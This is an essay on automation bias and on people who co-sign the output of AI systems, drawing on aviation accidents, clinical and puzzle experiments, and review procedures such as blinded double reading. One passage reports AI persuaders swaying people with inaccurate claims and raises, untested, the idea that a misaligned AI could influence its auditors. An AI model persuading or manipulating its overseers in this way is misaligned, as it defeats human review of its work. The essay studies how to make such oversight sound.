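A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices and individuals. "Cannot prevent" is fair if it means that no training has eliminated the bias. But a short explanation that cuts the rate from 64 to 43 percent is worthwhile if the effect lasts, though a single session with students isn't enough to establish that.

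### The false engine fire

In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, professional pilots saw a false fire message on the engine display. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could look for five other signs of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

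These pilots had a rule for this situation and agreed with it, but they didn't follow it. Shutting down an engine is defensible, since an aircraft can usually fly with one engine off and a real fire may be much worse.

Some pilots who failed to cross-check a message may have thought they had done so. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who remembers a second sign of fire believes that he confirmed the first, and he could honestly tell an investigator that he had cross-checked the message. The record would then contain a check that never happened, and he would have no reason to do anything differently next time. Pilots' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of how often they verify what a computer displays.

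The experiment with pilots also tested whether making them accountable for their decisions would help. Pilots whom the researchers made more accountable did not perform significantly better, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same association among students. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so the association isn't good evidence that an airline could improve checking by telling its pilots they will have to explain their decisions.

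It is less clear how much a second professional pilot helps. NASA ran a parallel experiment with two-pilot crews and found that automation bias persisted, but Skitka notes that the experiment included no pilots flying alone for comparison. Only the student experiment directly compared one person with two.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a fault that looked normal

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, stalled and crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. Three pilots were in the cockpit. The first officer, who was flying, had 4,000 hours in the air force but was new to the airline and on his 17th flight in a 737. The captain was his instructor and had almost 11,000 hours in 737s. The third pilot sat behind them as a safety pilot, to keep watch while the captain was teaching.

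The accident began with the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. It read about minus seven feet when the plane was at about 2,000 feet. When the crew began their final descent, the *autothrottle*, which controls engine power, used that reading and reduced power to idle, as it would just before touchdown.

In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) explains why this did not alarm the crew. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, leaving it above the normal glide path. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time, so they expected idle power. The display read "RETARD", which the 737 showed both during an ordinary descent and in the last moments of a landing. For 70 seconds, the aircraft descended and slowed as the crew intended.

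The aircraft should then have stopped slowing down, but it didn't. The autopilot was still following the glide path and had no control over engine power, so it held the nose at the angle the path required while the speed fell. The crew were completing the landing checklist during the 30 seconds in which the speed dropped below the target. They reacted when the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, but by then they were too low to recover.

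The crew had noticed and discussed the faulty altimeter earlier in the descent. They were using the right autopilot and the right flight computer, which had their own altimeter. Boeing's manuals and training suggested that this would protect the automation from a fault on the left, but did not mention that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on. Dekker concludes that the crew thought they had isolated the fault. If so, they had questioned the automation and acted on their doubt, but misunderstood how it worked.

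His evidence about what the manuals left out is stronger than his evidence about what the crew believed. He writes at one point that the crew "may have" set up the cockpit to isolate the fault, but by the end he treats this as their belief. A first officer normally uses the autopilot on his own side when he is flying, so the crew may have chosen it out of routine.

The misunderstanding explains why idle power seemed normal, but not why the crew missed the low airspeed. The airspeed indicators were working, and a pilot doesn't need to understand an autothrottle to see that the aircraft is too slow. Nobody looked, probably because of the checklist. Dekker adds that people find it very hard to notice when something fails to happen, in this case the power coming back up.

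The Dutch Safety Board was harder on the crew, concluding that they should have gone around because the approach was not stable at 1,000 feet. It also found that the same fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight flights, and that those crews had noticed it and controlled the power by hand. A crew could therefore catch the problem, though it would have been easier to notice on an approach where nobody expected idle power.

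Dekker found no persuasive sign that the approach was rushed or that crew resource management had broken down. The captain was popular, and the recording lacked the silences and overlapping talk that researchers associate with poor teamwork. The three pilots could all miss the problem without deferring to one another, because they had the same training, display and reason to expect idle power.

According to Dekker, the manufacturer responded to the accident by advising crews to mistrust the machine, stare harder at it and intervene earlier. He objected that one faulty altimeter could still cut engine power. This is a good objection because, although better monitoring would help, an autothrottle that compares both altimeters would protect a crew who were busy reading a checklist.

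### Warnings that crews must obey at once

For a few warnings, airlines teach pilots to act first and check afterwards. These include the ground-proximity warning to pull up and the *resolution advisory*, an instruction from the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) to climb or descend. A needless pull-up, like a needless go-around, does very little harm compared with a crash, so even a fairly unreliable warning is worth obeying.

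Pilots have another reason to follow TCAS instructions. When two aircraft are about to collide, their systems communicate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the opposite may fly into the other aircraft.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend.

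The Tupolev's first officer, who was not at the controls, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the first officer asked. He again mentioned the instruction to climb shortly before the collision. The DHL crew had followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending. They collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, and all 71 people aboard died.

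The first officer noticed the contradiction and voiced it, but his captain trusted the controller over TCAS. The choice was understandable at the time. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's own manual gave priority to the controller's instructions. But the controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew, and his radar picture was several seconds old. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when a controller tells them to do something else.

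The rule asks pilots to trust automation only in one narrow situation, where they have seconds to act, cannot see what the other crew is doing, and lose little by obeying a false alarm. Engineers and regulators had already compared TCAS with the alternative for that situation. A fire message is different because the crew usually have time to look for another sign of fire. An AI system that gives advice in words on many kinds of questions would rarely meet the conditions that justify obeying TCAS.

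### Flying with one pilot at the controls

If automation can fly most of a route, an airline may question whether it needs two pilots awake. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, only two pilots would be aboard, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. *Single-pilot operations* would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

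The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Dutch aerospace institute NLR, and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. One reason was the loss of the cross-check while one pilot rests. The study also cited incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and toilet breaks when only one pilot is at the controls.

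That finding is about missing proof and doesn't measure how many errors the second pilot would have caught. An American simulator experiment came closer to measuring the difference a second pilot makes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 36 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, some in pairs, some with the captain resting, and some alone. They faced problems including unreliable airspeed readings and a fuel leak. NASA's researchers later reported that the pilots coped with every failure, but that those flying alone had a much higher workload and rated their own safety and performance lower. Pilots who know they are in an experiment are probably more alert than someone alone in the fifth hour of a night flight.

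Designers could replace some of the cross-check with software that flags questionable entries regardless of the captain's rank. But the pilot would still have to decide whether to heed it, and might stop checking things it did not flag, as Skitka's students did. The software would also have to be independent of the systems it checked. On Flight 1951, a monitor that took its height from the left altimeter would have relied on the same wrong reading as the autothrottle.

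EASA once thought that extended minimum-crew operations might begin around 2027. After the study, it shelved that plan and began to examine whether "smart cockpit" technology could first make flights with two pilots safer. As of late 2026, European airliners still need two pilots.

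## People who approve the work of confident AI systems

Cockpit automation holds an altitude or flashes a warning. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can generate a proposed diagnosis, payment or change to a computer program, along with fluent reasons for it. The co-signer has to accept or reject an argument, so approving these proposals is more like checking a captain's decisions than watching a gauge.

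First officers have deferred because they thought the captain knew better, were afraid to object, or were used to obeying, or because a confident answer ended the discussion. Of these, fear should matter least with an AI system, so if it were the main cause of deference, people should reject the system's mistakes fairly easily.

### Correct judgements reversed by wrong advice

A reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation may have deferred to it, or might have made the same mistake without it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to record reviewers' judgements before showing them the recommendation, then count how many correct judgements they reverse after seeing it.

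Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them for over 15 years. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, they did so again with an AI system's figure on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing.

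In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Even so, the AI brought the experts' percentage estimates closer to the truth on average.

Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. But the 560 include estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the expert started out wrong, and wrong advice could not reverse a correct judgement in either case. Among correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice, the share reversed must be higher than 7 percent, and that share is the figure that matters for a co-signer. However, pathologists vary a good deal on this task, and nobody repeated it without the AI, so some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway.

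The experts rarely just copied the AI. Mostly they compromised with it, which researchers describe with a weight *w*:

final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × AI's estimate

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. The AI's advice had a weight of about 0.44. If an expert first estimates 20 percent and the AI's figure is 40, that weight makes the expert's final estimate about 29 percent. The adjustment feels cautious, but it crosses the threshold and changes the decision. This is *anchoring*, in which a figure people have seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The pull was weaker when the AI's figure was poor, but it didn't disappear.

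Other medical experiments report larger effects but don't isolate reversals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so even very experienced people doing their normal work got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists did not first rate the same mammograms alone, so these gaps include both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong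 ones.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. (In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.) About two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

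People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided, and the group without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles. If the whole drop came from the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, they lost about 27 correct answers in every 100 consultations. Assuming they were as good as the group without the chatbot, they would have got about 46 of those 100 right alone. By this rough estimate, the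 wrong advice made them miss more than half of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right.

It was reasonable for participants to expect a chatbot to be good at short puzzles, and a person who solves fewer than half of them should usually defer to a better source. The participants could still have caught many of the chatbot's mistakes with a few seconds of arithmetic. For example, a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together.

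People also felt more confident with the chatbot, averaging 77 percent compared with 65 percent without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. Co-signers look harder when they feel doubt, so advice that removes their doubt but leaves the error makes them less likely to check further.

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 percent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If feedback caused most of the improvement, the result gives little reason to expect the same from co-signers on rare decisions, who may wait years to learn that they approved a mistake.

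Capraro and colleagues deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy was 27 percent without the AI and 9 percent with it, and the share of people willing to admit that they didn't know fell from 44 percent to 3 percent. Paying for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16 percent and admissions of ignorance to 8 percent. The drop in admissions matters more for a co-signature, because a co-signer who can't judge a proposal ought to say so and withhold approval, and a ready-made answer seems to make people less inclined to do that.

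### Do people trust machines more than people?

Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved, on average, about 30 percent of the way towards another person's advice. They also cite figures of about 45 percent for algorithmic advice in experiments by Logg and colleagues, and 54 percent among general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. These figures suggest that people give machines more weight, but they come from different tasks and advisers of different quality. Giving machines more weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Moving halfway is sensible when an adviser is independent and about as accurate as oneself, so people may be giving human advice too little weight.

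As Shaw and Nave summarise the research, Logg and colleagues found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks, while Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. People may therefore quickly stop deferring to a system that makes frequent, visible errors, but continue deferring to one whose errors are rare or hard to recognise.

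People can also trust an AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Those with the model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

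A human reviewer who makes either kind of mistake can worsen the results of a good system. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited in Recchia and colleagues' work on overseeing AI, found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, the pair did better than either alone. A co-signer who can only veto can do less damage than a person who combines their own opinion with the AI's, but one who knows less than the system on every point has little to contribute.

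Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. Part of the success probably came from people who knew things the model did not. They could do well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, without spotting a flaw in its reasoning. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more. A co-signer may still have an advantage if they have information the AI lacks, such as what a supplier said on the telephone. Similarly, the flight engineer at Tenerife had heard a radio message that the captain seems to have missed.

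### Fear and obedience without a captain

A reviewer who objects to an AI system's decisions may fear a bad performance review from their employer, even if they don't worry about offending the system. A company that buys a system to process insurance claims faster may judge its reviewers by the number of claims they clear, and each refusal to approve a decision takes time. A reviewer who keeps refusing is also criticising the managers who chose the system. Following the company's approved software may be easier to justify afterwards than overruling it.

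None of these experiments included an employer with that kind of power. Their time limits are the closest match to the pressure for speed, and they had less effect than one might expect. In an experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. This group followed 72 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75 percent among people with unlimited time. The hurried group also solved fewer puzzles, but that matters less for a co-signer, who can refuse a wrong answer without finding the right one.

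Rosbach and colleagues also gave their experts only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The weight the experts gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but wrong advice led them to reverse the same number of correct judgements, 19, with and without the time limit. The reversed estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. A countdown in an experiment doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a heavy caseload and an impatient manager, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge for pathology.

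The evidence on obedience is mostly indirect. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, although nobody had ordered them to use it or agree with it. Heavy reliance on an AI therefore doesn't require a habit of obeying authority. An employer could still encourage obedience by presenting the system's recommendations as company policy, which might make them seem legitimate, as the guard's uniform did for the orders in Bickman's experiment.

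The person who approves an AI's work is formally senior to it. A coding agent, which writes and runs computer code, asks its user for permission, so the user resembles a captain monitoring a first officer. This removes the fear of a superior, but it doesn't guarantee a good check. In Dismukes and Berman's study, monitoring captains also missed most deviations.

### Does it matter how sure the AI sounds?

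A human expert who hesitates gives the listener a reason to check. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw argues that AI removes this cue because it "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely treats a subject as outside its area. This is plausible, especially given the Tenerife captain's emphatic "Oh, yes", but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not directly tested whether fluent, assured language makes people more likely to defer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave its wrong answers confidently, so their experiments can't show how people would have responded to a hesitant one.

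How an AI presents its advice seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms.

| Form of the advice | Cases the AI got wrong | Share of its wrong diagnoses that radiologists gave |
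|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 7 (counting the first on the list) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was wrong as well as its diagnosis. Radiologists agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis most often when it came first in a list of five possibilities, even though a list sounds less certain than a single answer. They may have found the list persuasive because it resembles the way doctors normally reason. But the AI failed on different cases in each format, and radiologists might have got some of those cases wrong without it. Spitzer and colleagues did not record the radiologists' diagnoses before showing them the advice, so they can't count how often radiologists reversed a diagnosis after seeing it.

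Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, while the other two formats made no clear difference. Reasoning can give a reviewer something to check, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. A co-signer probably benefits from an explanation only if they know enough to find a faulty step.

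### When a co-signer argues with the system

A captain may answer a challenge with irritation or silence. A chat system will nearly always reply, but the reply may not help. The system may change a correct recommendation because the co-signer sounded doubtful, so a changed answer does not show that the first one was wrong. It may also give more arguments for a wrong recommendation than the co-signer has time to check.

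The second danger has become more serious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the topics and prepare in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

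In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The people most like a doubtful co-signer are those who opposed a policy at the start. Forty-eight percent of them supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

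The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer expressions of doubt, and these differences did not explain its advantage. This is some evidence that a large supply of plausible facts matters more than a confident tone.

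Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A co-signer who asks an AI to justify a doubtful payment may therefore receive a long list of reasons and feel reassured by its length.

The results don't show that an AI could talk a trained auditor into signing. The participants discussed policies, which can't be correct or incorrect in the way a bank account number can. They had no duty to find mistakes and no documents to consult, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

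When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections, but it doesn't protect approvals, because a co-signer who changes their mind back months later has already approved the payment.

Independent research doesn't always protect a reviewer either. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that a language model was usually, but not always, correct. They read its long answers and could look things up online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who expect a system to be right may search for support and find it. Some participants also had guidance from the same model on how to check its claims, but it gave them no overall advantage. A check that the first signer designs is likely to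 repeat the first signer's mistakes.

### What an approval rate leaves out

The developer of a coding agent can easily count how often users approve the actions it proposes. A 96 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped checking, because they should approve 96 percent of the actions if 96 percent are fine. In the invented example below, two reviewers each see 1,000 actions, 40 of which are wrong.

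| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions rejected | 36 | 2 |
| Right actions rejected | 4 | 38 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong actions approved | 4 | 38 |

If *e* is the share of actions that are wrong, *R* the share of right actions that a reviewer approves, and *W* the share of wrong ones, then:

approval rate = (1 − e)R + eW

Deference to errors affects only *W*, which hardly affects the total when errors are rare. People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment followed 92.7 percent of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, they would follow 92.6 percent of all answers from a system that erred once in 100. If they rejected every wrong answer instead, the total would fall only to 91.8 percent, and a developer watching it would barely notice the improvement.

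Users of coding agents also reject actions for reasons unrelated to errors, such as a change of plan. They may approve an edit without reading it because they intend to test the program afterwards and can undo the change. This is sensible when an action is reversible, but it would not be for a bank transfer.

An organisation can measure *W* by planting errors, because it then knows which approvals are wrong. It would need to plant many, because if a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. To show that deference caused the misses, it would also need to give similar cases to reviewers who don't see the AI's recommendation. If those reviewers miss the same errors, the problem is the difficulty of the task. Asking reviewers immediately afterwards what they noticed would help separate inattention from a doubt they decided to ignore, though people's memories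 of their own checks are unreliable.

### How far the comparison with the captain goes

The comparison between co-signers and first officers holds best for trust. First officers have assumed that captains had good reasons for their decisions, and a co-signer can assume the same about an AI's answer, even on a point where the AI has no special knowledge.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to fear. Someone co-signing an AI's work is more likely to fear their employer than the AI, and that fear may disappear if the employer really wants objections. The co-signer can also veto the work without the AI's agreement, so it should matter less whether the AI heeds the challenge. The check is more likely to fail earlier, when the co-signer misses an error or doesn't trust their own doubt.

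A co-signer who is not afraid to object but stops looking for errors could therefore catch fewer than a nervous one. Suppose the first signer makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. A co-signer who rejects only 20 percent of an AI's errors, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, leaves 80. One who rejects 42 percent, as people did when given money and feedback, leaves 58. The earlier estimate for a co-signer who often hesitates to challenge a senior principal was 48. Puzzles designed to fool people exaggerate the problem, so these numbers are not a forecast.

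Some of the conditions that help pilots check each other have no good equivalent when a person co-signs an AI's work. A first officer can see the runway and the instruments without the captain's help, whereas a co-signer may see only the AI's summary. A captain who is tired or overloaded often shows it, but an AI's prose can be just as smooth when the AI is wrong. A co-signer who approves hundreds of proposals a day, and will suffer little from a bad one, also has less reason to pay attention than someone aboard the aircraft.

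No experiment described here tested trained co-signers with a real veto over rare and grave decisions. The AI errors were much too common to represent that situation. The chatbot was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and 12 of the 40 suggestions Dratsch's radiologists saw were wrong. The experiments also didn't give co-signers the same wrong recommendation while telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a senior person with power over their careers. That would be the most direct test of whether people defer to the two in the same way.

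Such a test would be hard to run realistically. If a system makes one serious error in 1,000 decisions, researchers would have to watch about 100,000 ordinary decisions to see 100 errors. They could plant errors more often, but reviewers who kept finding them would soon start looking harder than people normally do.

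## Sign-off rules that keep the second judgement independent

A co-signer can miss an error, notice it but distrust their own judgement, say nothing, or speak up without effect. Organisations can write sign-off rules to address each failure, but most rules help with only one or two, and researchers have tested only some of the rules.

### Answering before seeing the answer

In *commit-first review*, the co-signer records a judgement before seeing the first signer's. This helps the co-signer notice problems, because they have to examine the case to reach a judgement. It also helps keep them from trusting the first signer over their own doubts, which are harder to explain away once written down.

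Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 online workers. Each person saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw the suggestion at once, while others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which aim to make people think before they accept advice. One design made them answer first, then let them revise; another hid the suggestion until they asked for it; and the third made them wait 30 seconds to see it.

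| Meals the AI got wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | No suggestion given |

The forcing designs more than tripled the correct answers, but people with no AI still did far better. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57 percent against 56), which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's good advice. A co-signer with a veto can accept that trade-off when a needless refusal causes only a delay.

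People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong. A company that chooses review software by user satisfaction may therefore pick the version that catches the fewest errors.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Perhaps people can check a plate of food more easily than a prediction about a stranger. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 answers from 27 people who had first disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The sample is small, but the result suggests that answering first protects co-signers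 less when they are unsure.

A company can make the first answer harder to abandon by having software compare the two judgements and hold the decision if they differ. This also helps co-signers who are reluctant to voice disagreement, because they don't have to announce it themselves. However, somebody must work through every case from the beginning, which loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

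### What radiologists learned from reading twice

Breast-screening programmes have used separate judgements on a much larger scale. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The software can hide the first reader's opinion, so the second reader sees only the word "Entered".

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with those who could not, using screening data from 1.12 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. Visibility made no difference when the first reader saw nothing suspicious. Seeing the first opinion therefore swayed second readers only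 towards recall, whereas a co-signer mostly needs protection from a mistaken all-clear. However, about 95 percent of readings are all-clears, so seeing one more tells the second reader very little, and a chief executive's approval may influence a co-signer more.

Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second reader did not clearly change how many cancers they found. Centres that hid it recalled slightly fewer women, but their first readers also recalled fewer. Hiding the opinion can't have caused that difference among first readers, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch programme without a third reader, which detected 83 percent of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first's opinion and 76 percent when they could, though hiding the opinion led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

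In Scottish breast cancer screening, second readers start without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 cases read by 11 people. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than them. Agreement fell as the second reader's own experience rose, when it should have risen if experienced readers were simply more accurate. This looks like an authority gradient, although the records don't show who looked at the first opinion. Agreement had no measurable link with the number of cancers found.

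A second reader adds work and recalls even when the check succeeds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a Dutch region, the second reader raised the number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings from 6.2 to 7.0 and the number of recalls from 30 to 36. That is seven or eight extra recalls for each extra cancer found, in addition to reading every mammogram twice.

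An organisation also has to decide what happens when the two judgements differ. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) recombined more than 41,000 past decisions from ten datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 percent of disagreements. By contrast, people who had the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer 80 percent of the time. People often get the same cases wrong as an AI, so a tie-breaker can overrule a co-signer who is right.

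The vote did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. For a rare and grave decision, letting a disagreement stop the decision is safer than settling the disagreement by majority. Between 22 and 49 percent of Berger's cases needed a tie-breaker, but more accurate signers would disagree less often. In the earlier example, signers with error rates of 1 and 5 percent disagreed in about 6 percent of decisions.

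### A stop without blame

Under a *no-blame stop*, either signer can halt a decision without having to prove the other wrong or being blamed for it. This makes doubts easier to voice, because "I'm holding this until we've checked the account" is easier to say than "you're wrong". Doubts are also more likely to be heeded, because the decision stays on hold even if the first signer disagrees.

Airlines' go-around policies work in a similar way, but crews still continue most unstable approaches, so a right to stop does little for people who see no reason to use it. The support for such a right in offices is mainly opinion. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the AI adviser Dan Leiva argues that if stopping carries a penalty, "no one's going to push the red button". That is very plausible, but he offers no measurements.

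The rule also has to specify who can end the stop. If the chief executive can lift it alone, the co-signer is back to arguing with the chief executive. A better rule specifies what fact would settle the matter, such as the supplier's confirmation of its bank details, and refers any remaining dispute to someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. This causes delays, including some from co-signers who stop too much. A company can review the pattern of stops every few months without asking co-signers to justify each one.

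### Reasons for saying yes

Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person can press "approve" without understanding anything. He proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. "I approved this because the account number matches the signed contract" meets the test because an auditor can compare the numbers, while "Looks fine" gives the auditor nothing to check.

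Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Reviewers should have to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, because approving is less work if only refusals need a written explanation.

Written reasons mainly help with noticing, since the co-signer has to find something to cite. These two works offer proposals, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) provides some evidence from AI-assisted writing. Of the designs it tested, the one that focused on assumptions worked best, reducing over-reliance on the AI without adding mental effort. Lumbroso also cites research in which an AI's explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers, while a source they could check helped them tell them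 apart. A co-signer's reasons should therefore be based on a document that the AI did not write.

Writing reasons takes a few minutes per decision, and it can become a routine in which a co-signer pastes the same sentence every time or asks the AI to write it.

### Planted errors

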